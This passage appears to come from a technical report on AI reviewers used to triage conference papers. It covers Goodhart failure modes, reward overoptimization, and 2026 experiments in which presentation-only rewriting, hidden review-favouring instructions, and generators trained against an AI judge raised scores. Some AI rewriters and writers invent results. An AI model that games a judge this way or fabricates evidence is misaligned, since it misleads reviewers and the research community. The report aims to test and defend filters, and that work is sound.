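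Suppose that 1 per cent of responses suit a given prompt. With 600 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 2.3σ, which can be reached at a divergence of about 2.6 nats, equivalent to picking the best of 34 candidates. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.2σ, reached at 8.7 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 16,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore less than doubles the possible gain.

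Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they took the best gold score at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added noise to the comparisons. The experiment clearly shows that returns to data diminish steeply, but it is less decisive about the exact formula. The researchers did not test the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

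The theorem also gives a ceiling that stays flat when K is too large. This ceiling shows where more optimization stops being useful, but not how far quality then falls.

An operator who trains a filter on expert judgements soon gains little from collecting more. In the example, doubling the comparisons from 600 to 1,200 raises the ceiling by 12 per cent, while doubling them from 300,000 to 600,000 raises it by 4 per cent. The rule is less useful for a general-purpose model that the operator has only prompted, because nothing in its training data obviously corresponds to M.

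### Choosing among submissions and rewording one

Best-of-n can improve quality a great deal or not at all, depending on how the candidates differ. Suppose first that they are different papers, and that the filter's score is quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, then quality accounts for a quarter (0.5²) of the variance in scores and error for the rest.

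Suppose scores and quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring paper averages 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in quality. This is half of what choosing by quality itself would give. The top-scoring paper of 1,000 averages 1.6, so stricter selection still yields better papers, even though the winners' high scores come more from error than from quality.

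Now suppose an author rewords one paper 20 times, and the versions' scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 20 normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version gains about 0.9 points (1.87 × 0.5) on average. The paper's quality stays the same because the evidence has not changed.

That is enough to affect whether a paper passes a cut-off. If scores in the pool follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point and the top 17 per cent pass, the cut-off is 0.95 points above the average. A paper that would score average with typical wording has a 3 per cent chance of passing with one random wording and a 44 per cent chance with the highest-scoring of 20.

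Both calculations follow from one formula. If candidates vary in quality with variance V and in error with variance W, and the highest of n normal draws lies m standard deviations above the mean, then the winner gains

m V / √(V + W)

in quality and m√(V + W) in score. Among different papers V is large. Among rewordings of one paper it is zero. An author who tries 20 versions with different experiments as well as different wording falls between the two. If quality varies between the versions with a standard deviation of 0.3 and wording adds 0.5, the best version gains 1.1 points in score, of which 0.3 is real improvement.

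The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Choosing the best of 100 papers involves more divergence than choosing the best of 20 rewordings, yet only the choice among papers improves quality. An operator needs to compare how much the score varies when only the wording changes with the score gap between good and poor papers. If wording moved GPT-5's scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 15 rewordings would be enough to cancel the 0.87-point gap between accepted and rejected ICLR papers mentioned earlier.

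### When a few errors are enormous

Choosing the top papers works well in this arithmetic because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Extreme values are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting for a high enough score can bring no improvement at all.

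If a score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of submissions above a cut-off falls back to the average of the whole pool as the cut-off rises. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, the average above the cut-off keeps rising without bound. A very high score requires either exceptional quality or a very large error. When very large errors are more common than exceptional quality, they produce almost all of the highest scores, and they occur in good and poor submissions alike.

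In a crude example with invented numbers, a filter ranks 10,000 papers by scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. Ten papers of average quality contain something that makes the AI reviewer malfunction and give them an enormous score. The top 100 papers still average 1.2 standard deviations above mean quality, compared with 1.3 without the malfunctions. But the top ten are the papers that caused the malfunctions, so they average zero instead of 1.7. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows more generally that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

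Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also ran an automated search for texts with unusually high rewards, but the rewards it found were only modest. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and a person trying to game a filter will try texts that random sampling rarely produces.

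Overoptimization should not happen when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad items and has large errors only for items near the average, so selecting for extreme scores mostly picks near-average items. An AI reviewer would have this fault if it scored terrible and outstanding papers accurately but sometimes gave a competent paper with nothing new in it far too high a score.

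Scoring papers from 1 to 5 limits the size of any error the filter can make, which prevents the extreme failure in the theorems. Bad papers can still get into the queue, because an error that adds 2 points can be enough to put a paper above the cut-off.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a score can diverge from the goal it is meant to measure. In the paper's basic model, a regulator admits everything that scores above a threshold, as a triage filter with a fixed cut-off does.

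Regressional failure occurs because scores are noisy, and selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. A conference that takes its 100 highest-scoring papers will therefore find them worse than their scores suggest. This happens with any imperfect score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind of failure to beat, because an operator who knows how noisy the score is can lower expectations accordingly. But if the score is equally noisy for every paper, this correction lowers high scores without changing their order, so the same papers reach the experts.

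Extremal failure happens when selecting for high scores favors submissions unlike any on which people checked the score. Suppose that, among papers of up to 20 pages, those with more experiments tend to be better, and an AI reviewer learns to reward the number of experiments. A paper-writing program then submits 80 pages of trivial experiments. The reviewer may have learned the pattern correctly for the papers it saw, but the pattern doesn't hold for a paper like this one. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be sudden.

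In causal failure, the person using a measure breaks its link to quality by intervening on the measure. For example, a conference might notice that papers with published code are usually more reliable and start requiring code from everyone. Careful researchers used to publish code because they had already made it work. Under the rule, every paper comes with code, some of which doesn't run, so having code no longer distinguishes careful work from careless work, and the papers may be no more reliable than before.

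Adversarial failure requires someone else with a goal of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one form of it to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. For example, an author might run a draft past an AI reviewer 20 times and submit the version it scores highest. Another form is named after a story about colonial India, in which officials offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The triage equivalent would be a programmer who adds a fault to a shared project so that someone can report it for a bounty.

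These kinds often occur together. The author with 20 versions exploits noise in the score and may also end up with a style of paper that the developers never tested the AI reviewer on.

Gao and colleagues use the same categories to interpret their curves. They attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional failure, which slows the gain in gold score without reversing it. They attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal failure. They do not expect their results to capture adversarial failure, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves might break down for more capable models. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists systems that exploit the biases of an AI judge or tamper with the tests meant to check them, so gaming may not follow the smooth curves measured in 2022.

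### Where triage differs from training a model

The experiments resemble triage most closely when a developer trains a paper-writing program on an AI reviewer's scores, because that is reinforcement learning against a proxy. They apply less closely to a crowd of authors.

Submitters optimize without a KL penalty, but so did most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, and when they did use the penalty, its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping earlier. The bigger difference is that submitters decide for themselves when to stop, which they do when they run out of time or money or expect to pass. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies AI agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect goal. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and competence causes the damage, so limiting an agent's capabilities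 by the right amount prevents disaster and still produces valuable results. The operator of a filter cannot limit submitters in the way a developer can limit a model.

Authors often don't see the score, either. In the experiment, the proxy scored every candidate, but an author may learn only whether a paper passed, months later, and has to practise on a different AI reviewer. How much of the gain remains depends on transfer, the degree to which a submission optimized against one AI reviewer also scores higher with another. If wording changes both reviewers' scores by similar amounts and the effects have a correlation of 0.5, an author who gains 0.9 points with the practice reviewer can expect to gain about half that with the real one.

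But many authors can learn from one another. A thousand authors who each try 20 wordings test 20,000 in total. If the same phrases help any paper and authors share what works, the best wording could add about 2 points, more than twice what a single author would find.

Differences in how much authors optimize also matter, more than the average amount does. If every paper gained the same 0.9 points and the filter passed a fixed number of papers, the queue would not change. The table shows the effect when only half the authors reword their papers. It assumes, as before, that scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and that every reworded paper gains 0.93 points.

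| Who rewords | Correlation between score and quality |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 |
| Half of the authors, at random | 0.45 |
| The authors of the better half of papers | 0.69 |
| The authors of the worse half | 0.14 |

The amount of rewording is the same in the last three rows. The filter improves if careful authors do most of it, because polish then becomes a sign of quality, but it becomes nearly useless if authors of weak papers do most of it. Now that rewording takes almost no effort, authors who expect to pass have less reason to do it than those who expect to fail, which pushes a filter towards the last row.

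Triage has an advantage over training because a high score only gets a submission read, whereas a language model in training responds directly to the proxy score. Experts can still reject the submission, and the operator can then change the filter, for instance by retraining it or combining several AI reviewers. Gaming therefore takes up the experts' time, as in the earlier example of 3,000 submissions, before it leads to any wrong acceptance.

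This protection works only if the experts can see past good presentation, and only for the papers that reach them. When a filter passes a fixed number of papers, each poor paper that gets in through better wording displaces another. If the displaced paper is good, no expert sees it, so nobody corrects the mistake.

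## Testing the filter with rewritten submissions

Before putting a filter into use, its operator can measure how much rewording changes the scores by rewriting old submissions and scoring them again. This method, called presentation-only rewriting, changes a submission's wording and framing but not its evidence.

Several groups published experiments of this kind on AI reviewers in 2026. Their results range from almost no effect to more than a point on a ten-point scale, largely because the groups ran different tests.

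### A test in six steps

The operator needs past submissions that experts have judged. Most should be poor, because the test measures how many poor papers rewriting would push into the queue.

1. Hold the evidence fixed. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, divide each paper into three zones. Data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results may not change at all. Descriptions of methods and results may change in wording but not in fact. The abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion may change freely, provided they make no claim that the original paper doesn't support. Software can compare the numbers in the two versions, but a person has to compare the claims.

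2. Rewrite the papers. Authors will put in very different amounts of effort, so the test should include both a single automated rewrite and a search over many rounds that uses the AI reviewer's comments.

3. Score the rewritten papers with fresh reviews. A search keeps the versions that scored well, and some of those were lucky. Suppose an AI reviewer's scores for the same paper vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If a program reviews eight equally good versions once each and keeps the highest, the winner's score will be about 0.4 points too high. New reviews remove this error.

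4. Score unedited copies again as well. Papers that failed the filter include some unlucky ones, whose scores tend to rise on a second run even if nobody has touched them. Suppose scores average 5 and two runs have a correlation of 0.8. Papers that scored 3 the first time will average 5 + 0.8 × (3 − 5) = 3.4 the second time. Without these controls, the operator would credit the rewriting with 0.4 points that it did not earn.

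5. Give the rewritten papers to a held-out judge, an assessor that the rewriting program could not query. If the gain disappears, the program had probably found a quirk of one AI reviewer.

6. Have experts rate both versions blind. Each expert should see only one version of a paper and should not know whether it is the original.

The operator should report the change in pass rates as well as the average gain in score, because a higher score only matters if it takes a paper over the cut-off. The filter in the earlier example passed 80 per cent of good papers and 10 per cent of poor ones. If rewriting raised the false-pass rate to 25 per cent, a pass would multiply the odds that a paper is good by 3.2 instead of 8, and precision would fall from 47 to 26 per cent.

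This test leaves out hidden instructions, such as invisible text that tells an AI reviewer to write a favourable review, because conferences already ban them and organizers can find them by inspecting the file. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, note that ICLR and the computer-vision conference CVPR treat such instructions as collusion, and that penalties at the International Conference on Machine Learning can extend to an author's other submissions. Ordinary rewriting breaks no such rule and looks like the editing any careful author does.

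### The rewriting experiments

Baumann and colleagues tested whether an author could raise a paper's AI review score with minimal effort. They gave a language model the paper's source text and an AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. The model rewrote each paper once, for about $0.25. They did this for 60 ICLR 2026 papers under 24 conditions, combining four wordings of the request, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition.

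The rewriting sometimes changed the evidence, though. The model had instructions to resolve every weakness in the review and to add missing content. The researchers read five papers that had gained at least a point and found mostly changes of style, but one had a new section with invented accuracy figures and another had a new theorem without a proof. The 0.45 points therefore measure the effect of unsupervised rewriting, which sometimes changed content as well as presentation.

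Li and colleagues changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5 per cent of the text in their conference papers. They used 100 papers and based their main results on 80 that conferences had rejected, half of them written by people and half by AI. Their program tried three strategies: paraphrasing the abstract, strengthening its claims, and writing a new one from a summary of the paper. In most settings it wrote four versions in each of five rounds, scored each version six times and kept the best. This took about five minutes and cost about $1 for a ten-page paper.

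The researchers then compared eight reviews of the original with eight of the winning version. With the best of the three strategies, the average score rose for more than 60 per cent of papers, and the rise was statistically significant for about 38 per cent. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points when the AI reviewer was Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 when it was GPT 5.4 Mini. The program had less success with 20 medical papers from the journal Nature Communications, for which the researchers tried only the new abstracts. Scores rose significantly for four of them with Gemini and for one with GPT.

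Yang and colleagues let their program change much more of the text, guided by the reviews. They collected over 500 unpublished AI preprints, leaving out those that AI reviewers had scored very high or very low. In each round, the program picked out complaints that recurred across three reviews, edited the paper and obtained three new reviews. It kept the new version only if the reviews had become more favourable and that version's combined score beat the best so far. After at most eight rounds, scores had risen by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1 per cent of papers had gained at least a point.

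The table shows the results for each AI reviewer. The last two columns give the reviewers' average scores for 64 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025, which the researchers used to check the scores against real decisions.

| AI reviewer | Before | After | Gained at least 1 point | Rejected ICLR papers | Accepted ICLR papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% | 5.14 | 6.08 |
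| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% | 5.37 | 6.31 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% | 5.26 | 6.43 |

With both Claude reviewers, rewriting raised the preprints' scores by more than the gap between the average rejected and average accepted ICLR paper. But the preprints started well below the rejected average, so rewriting only brought them up to about that level. With GPT-5-mini, they ended about two-thirds of the way from the rejected average to the accepted average. This kind of rewriting would therefore produce many false passes at a venue with a cut-off near 5, but fewer than the average gain suggests at one with a cut-off near 6.

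Hatzel and colleagues had an openly available model, Qwen3.6-35B, review and edit their 984 papers, with at most one edit in each of ten rounds. When the model could make only cosmetic edits, 36 per cent of papers ended with a higher score and 22 per cent with a lower one. When the researchers re-scored unedited papers, 27 per cent went up and 28 per cent went down, so most of the 36 per cent would probably have risen without the edits. The remaining effect is real but small, with a Cohen's d (the average change divided by a standard deviation) of 0.20.

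Two earlier methods worked on a smaller scale. Tzu-Ling Lin and colleagues, in *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), raised AI reviewers' scores by making changes such as substituting synonyms and swapping characters in selected parts of a paper. Masahiro Kaneko's *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes a search over paraphrases of the abstract, guided by the AI reviewer's score. According to Yang and colleagues, the search tries eight candidates in each of 32 steps and needs more than 2,000 model calls per paper.

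### Why the results differ

The percentages in these studies count different things.

| Study | What could change | Search | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | The main text | One rewrite | Average gain |
| Li and colleagues | The abstract | About 20 versions, best one kept | A significant rise over eight reviews |
| Yang and colleagues | Text outside the evidence | Up to 8 rounds, best version kept | A gain of at least 1 point out of 10 |
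| Hatzel and colleagues | Wording and structure | 10 rounds, last version kept | Any rise |

Li and colleagues averaged the gains over only the 38 per cent of papers that passed their test. If the other 62 per cent gained nothing on average, the average gain over all papers was about 0.5 points with Gemini (0.38 × 1.31) and 0.3 with GPT, close to the 0.45 that Baumann and colleagues found. Chance alone cannot explain why 38 per cent passed. A paper whose abstract made no difference had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test for each of the three strategies, and so at most a 15 per cent chance of passing for at least one.

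Search effort makes a large difference. Yang and colleagues ran four methods on the same papers with the same AI reviewers. A single rewrite, modelled on Baumann and colleagues' method, added 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Searching over abstracts, as Kaneko does, but with 24 candidates instead of 256, added 0.46 and 0.27. A program that revised the whole paper for eight rounds using a fixed set of edits added 0.90 and 0.55. The full method, which chose edits to address the reviewers' complaints and discarded versions that did not help, added 1.53 and 1.02. It used no more reviews than the program with fixed edits, so how a submitter uses feedback matters as well as how much they get.

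More computing power may raise the gains further. Li and colleagues picked one paper whose score their program had not raised significantly and gave it about 17 times the usual computing budget. The score rose by about a point, on top of the half-point it had already gained. One hand-picked paper is weak evidence about the average, but the result suggests that a short search can make a filter look safer than it is.

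Hatzel and colleagues' program kept editing whether or not the last edit had helped, and they compared the tenth version with the original. An author would keep the best version, so the study probably understates what an author could gain from the same edits.

Keeping the highest-scoring version favors lucky scores, but luck cannot explain most of the gain Yang and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet 4's scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.28, so the average of three reviews has a standard deviation of about 0.16. If all eight versions were equally good, the highest of their eight averages would be about 0.23 points too high. Even if the researchers had reported the same scores they used to pick the winner, luck would explain only 0.23 of the 1.47 points. It would explain less for the other two reviewers.

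The Qwen reviewer was much noisier. With the prompt Hatzel and colleagues used for this experiment, its score varied across the three runs for 79 per cent of papers. This noise moves many papers up or down without any edit. It probably also weakens the search, because the editing model spends some of its rounds addressing criticisms that another run would not have raised.

Low-scoring papers, which have more room to rise, gained more than others. Li and colleagues' best strategy significantly raised the scores of more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, compared with less than 30 per cent of borderline papers. Hatzel and colleagues found a larger effect for papers that the conference had rejected (d = 0.32) than for accepted ones (d = 0.13).

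Hatzel and colleagues also adapted Baumann and colleagues' prompt by removing instructions that could lead to more than cosmetic changes. With this version, 31 per cent of papers scored higher and 25 per cent scored lower. The effect was tiny (d = 0.07) and not significant at their threshold of p < 0.001. This fails to extend the earlier result but does not directly contradict it, since the model, the papers and the editing procedure were all different. Yang and colleagues found gains from a single rewrite, which makes it more likely that the effect is real but depends on the AI reviewer.

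When the model was allowed to invent experiments, results and sources, scores rose for 36 per cent of papers, the same share as with cosmetic edits, but fell for 28 per cent. The overall effect (d = 0.10) was half that of cosmetic editing. The model almost always described additional experiments and rarely altered numbers. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training limited the model's fabrication, or that the AI reviewer penalized additions that contradicted other parts of the paper. Their result therefore doesn't show how an AI reviewer would treat skilful fabrication.

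### What the AI reviewers responded to

Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the reviews before and after each round of editing. Praise became stronger in 86.1 per cent of rounds. Criticism became milder in 68.4 per cent and harsher in the other 31.6 per cent. Criticism also became harsher in 15.8 per cent of the rounds in which the score rose, so new praise could outweigh it. The comparison was not fully independent, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three AI reviewers in the test. In a separate check, the model identified the direction of the difference in 85 to 96 per cent of pairs of human reviews whose scores differed by at least three points.

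Reframing a paper worked better than polishing its sentences. The program kept 49 per cent of the versions in which it had changed how the paper was positioned against earlier research, and 45 per cent of those with a longer discussion of the existing results. It kept only 28 per cent of the versions with polished sentences, slightly below the 31 per cent average for all rounds. These figures don't isolate the effect of each edit, because the program chose edits in response to the reviews and often made several at once. An operator could find out which edits matter by assigning them at random.

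The abstracts in Li and colleagues' experiment fit the same pattern. Rewriting them raised the marks for soundness and contribution more than the mark for presentation. The new abstracts were also no more fluent, at least as measured by how well GPT-2 XL, an older language model, could predict the text. This is weak evidence about how easy the abstracts were to read, because predictable text is not necessarily clear.

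One paper in Yang and colleagues' experiment shows how reframing can work. It proposed a way to measure the quality of a data-analysis technique and tested it on two datasets. The AI reviewer gave it 3 out of 10 and criticized two datasets as too few for a leading conference. The rewritten paper described the same two datasets as complementary, and the AI reviewer listed this as a strength, though it still made a milder criticism of the narrow experiments. Of the six original criticisms, three disappeared and three became milder, and the score rose to 6. The researchers chose this paper as an illustration, so it is not typical, but it shows an AI reviewer adopting a paper's description of its own work.

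When a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, such as tests on a single dataset, its score improved mostly in the first few rounds of rewriting and levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5. Such gaps evidently still lowered the AI reviewers' scores somewhat. An operator can look for a similar plateau by plotting the scores of known poor papers against the number of rounds.

### Transfer to other AI reviewers

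Authors often have to practise on a different AI reviewer from the one a venue uses. Yang and colleagues tested how much of the gain carries over by optimizing papers against one AI reviewer and scoring them with the other two. The table gives the average gain in points.

| Optimized against | Scored by Sonnet 4 | Scored by Sonnet 4.5 | Scored by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
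| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

The average gain was 1.42 points when the same model did the rewriting and the scoring, and 0.88 when a different model did the scoring, so about 60 per cent of the gain carried over. The average was 1.50 between the two Claude models and 0.57 between Claude and GPT. All nine values are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests a very small subset, perhaps five papers with three reviews each, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single value.

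Li and colleagues also found that the gains transferred between models from different companies. Fewer papers showed a significant rise with a new AI reviewer, but those that did gained about as much as before. Gemini's scores rose more than GPT's, whichever model had guided the search. Li and colleagues regard these results as roughly a lower limit, because their program did not search for abstracts that would score well with several models at once.

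Changing the instructions also gives little protection. Yang and colleagues optimized papers for the ICLR reviewing guidelines, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score them under those of two other conferences. Scores rose by 1.20 points on ICLR's scale of 1 to 10 and by 0.60 and 0.53 points on the other conferences' scales of 1 to 6, which is 13, 12 and 11 per cent of the range, respectively.

If a rewrite raises the filter's score but not the score from a held-out AI judge, the gain is probably specific to the filter. If both scores rise, the paper may have improved, or the two models may share a weakness. An AI judge should at least come from a different developer than the filter, and a human judge is better still.

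### Whether the rewritten papers are better

Perhaps the rewritten papers deserved their higher scores. Conferences ask reviewers to assess clarity, and readers will not credit a contribution they cannot find. An honest comparison with earlier research or a more careful statement of its claims can also improve a paper. Yang and colleagues concede that the same edit may clarify one paper and oversell another. Hatzel and colleagues leave open how much their edited papers really improved, since the cosmetic edits included a good deal of restructuring.

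Baumann and colleagues reply that automated rewriting adds no experiments, caters to the AI reviewer's preferences and involves no human oversight. They also found that rewriting made papers more alike, raising the average similarity of their opening sections by 6.5 per cent. These are good reasons to worry about the practice, but a paper could still be clearer after such a rewrite.

One paper gained at least a point when it contained invented accuracy figures, which cannot make a paper better. In Yang and colleagues' example, the AI reviewer's assessment of the experiments changed even though the number of datasets stayed the same. In Li and colleagues' experiment, scores rose for paraphrases that were meant to add no information and for abstracts with stronger claims. The higher scores for stronger claims would be the clearest sign of gaming if the claims had gone beyond the evidence, but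 Li and colleagues also instructed the model to avoid exaggeration, so some of the abstracts may have been bolder without being wrong.

Part of the gain is therefore almost certainly undeserved, but the experiments cannot be used to measure how much. None of these four groups reports having experts re-rate the edited papers. Li and colleagues assume that experts would rate both versions about equally. Hatzel and colleagues call a comparison by human reviewers the best experiment and leave it to future work.

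Yang and colleagues asked three annotators to compare 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers and judge whether the scientific content was the same. The annotators didn't know which version was the original. On a scale from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same), experimental set-up averaged 1.93 and method 1.87, but results averaged 1.60 and main claims only 0.97. The researchers conclude that the core content survived, but by their own threshold a third of the pairs (10 of 30) did not keep their content. The low score for claims means that many rewrites changed what was claimed from the same evidence. An operator who repeats this check should include some pairs with only trivial differences, to learn how often annotators see a change where there is none.

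To find out how much of a gain is undeserved, the operator can compare the AI reviewer's response with the experts'. Their scales differ, so each change should be divided by the gap that the same reviewer, human or AI, leaves between good and poor papers:

undeserved gain = (AI gain − control gain) / AI gap − expert gain / expert gap.

Suppose the AI reviewer raises the scores of rewritten papers by 1.0 point and those of unedited controls by 0.1, and normally scores good papers 0.9 points above poor ones. Subtracting the controls' increase leaves a gain of 0.9 points, equal to the reviewer's full gap between good and poor papers. Experts raise the rewritten papers' scores by 0.3 points, one-fifth of their normal gap of 1.5. The undeserved gain from the AI reviewer is therefore four-fifths of the gap between a good paper and a poor one.

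Experts should give separate marks for clarity, soundness and significance. If rewriting a paper raises their marks only for clarity, but the AI reviewer also raises its mark for soundness, the filter is treating better writing as better evidence. A venue that wants correct and important papers should not count clearer writing as an improvement in what the filter selects, even if readers appreciate it.

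The expert comparison needs fewer reviews if the effect is large. If the error in an individual expert's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, having one expert score each version of 100 papers gives a margin of error of about 0.4 points. These 200 reviews could show whether experts also see a gain of 1.2 points, but could barely distinguish a gain of 0.45 from none. Using three experts for each version would reduce the margin to about 0.24 points but require 600 reviews.

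## Testing the filter with generators built to please it

The rewriting tests start from a paper that already exists. Other systems write the whole submission with an AI reviewer's scores to guide them, so they can change the topic, the method and the claimed results as well as the wording. The AI reviewer, or any other program that scores drafts, is the system's judge. It can enter the system in three ways:

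- As a reward in training, which makes high-scoring papers more likely even when the judge is no longer available.
- As a selector among drafts, in a best-of-n search. Each submission then costs many drafts and many reviews.
- As a source of feedback. The generator reads the judge's comments and revises the draft. Yang and colleagues did this with existing papers when they raised scores by 1.21 points without changing the evidence.

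### High AI scores and low human ones

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a judge both as a reward and as a selector in *CycleResearcher*. The judge, CycleReviewer, is a language model trained on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The model that writes the papers, CycleResearcher, was trained on about 12,700 accepted machine-learning papers. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) gives this system as its example of using a generated review to improve the paper.

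In each round of reward training, the writer received lists of references and wrote three papers from each. CycleReviewer scored all three, and training made the writer more likely to produce papers like the highest-scoring one and less likely to produce papers like the lowest. The writer invented all its experimental results to save time. CycleReviewer could therefore reward a result for looking convincing without being able to check whether anyone had obtained it.

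The smallest version of the writer averaged 5.36 on CycleReviewer's scale of 1 to 10, compared with 5.12 without the reward training. Keeping the best of 100 papers raised the average much more, to 7.02. If the scores follow a bell curve, that rise of 1.66 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.66, and picking the better of two drafts would add 0.37 points, more than the 0.24 gained from the reward training.

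Three experts in language processing then scored papers the program had selected from 100 drafts, along with papers from an earlier version of another system, the AI Scientist.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by conferences | 5.69 | 6.44 |
| Preprints (AI score) or ICLR submissions (human score) | 5.24 | 5.54 |
| CycleResearcher, one draft | 5.36 | not scored |
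| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers well above accepted ones, but the experts scored them below the average submission. The gain from selection was 3.7 times the 0.45-point gap between CycleReviewer's scores for accepted papers and preprints, which was the difference the judge was supposed to detect.

The human scores for ICLR papers came from the conference's own reviewers, and the three experts may have been stricter. The experts also scored no unselected drafts, so we can't tell how selection affected the papers' quality. Including ten unselected drafts in each expert's pile would have given some indication. Part of the 1.66 points may also be luck, if the program chose the winners using the same scores that went into the reported averages.

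Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the writer could learn to exploit weaknesses in CycleReviewer. To check for this, they trained a second judge on reviews of papers that CycleReviewer had not learned from. It gave CycleResearcher's papers an average of 5.29, compared with 5.36 from the original judge, and they took this as a sign of genuine research ability. But both judges started from the same language model and learned from reviewers at the same conference, so they probably share many weaknesses. The comparison also leaves out the second judge's score for the writer before reward training, so it cannot show how much of the 0.24-point gain a new judge would confirm. Finally, it covers only the average of 5.36, although the check was more important for the selected papers, which had a much larger gain.

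### The same accuracy, but more false passes

The AI Scientist's developers also built a judge, and they tested it more thoroughly. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which proposes an idea, searches the literature, runs experiments in code and writes the paper. The developers' Automated Reviewer produces five reviews of a paper, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject. They used it to compare versions of the AI Scientist, so it could influence which designs they kept, even though it was not used to train the models.

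The Automated Reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Human reviewers in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS also reached 66 per cent, but they made different errors. The Automated Reviewer accepted 83 per cent of the good papers and 52 per cent of the poor ones, while the humans accepted 48 and 17 per cent.

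This difference matters for a triage filter. If 10 per cent of submissions are good, 15 per cent of those the Automated Reviewer accepts would be good, compared with 24 per cent of those human reviewers accept. Raising the Automated Reviewer's cut-off would bring the two figures closer, since both had an AUC of 0.65. The comparison is rough because the Automated Reviewer and the humans judged different papers.

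The Automated Reviewer gave the AI Scientist's papers steadily higher scores as newer language models became available, until they approached the borderline for a conference workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference. Lu and colleagues expect the papers to keep improving. The improvement may well be real, but scores would also have risen if newer models had only become better at writing the kind of paper the reviewer scores highly.

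For a human check, the researchers submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop with the organizers' consent. They had picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit the papers. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which. One paper received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Three papers are too few to measure a gap between AI and human scores. At a workshop that accepts 70 per cent of submissions, there is about a one-in-five chance that at most one of three ordinary papers would be accepted.

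### Papers with no experiments behind them

Human scores matter less when researchers know a paper is worthless because they had it made that way. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write complete papers about experiments that never took place, with invented data and figures based on that data. They told it to use one of five tricks, or all five together.

Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the researchers averaged the models' scores. The researchers used 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions to set two cut-offs. The first, 7, came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of 32 per cent. The second was 6.67, and real papers scoring at least that had an estimated even chance or better of acceptance.

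| Trick | Passed at 7 | Passed at 6.67 | Papers with an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to flatter the method | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
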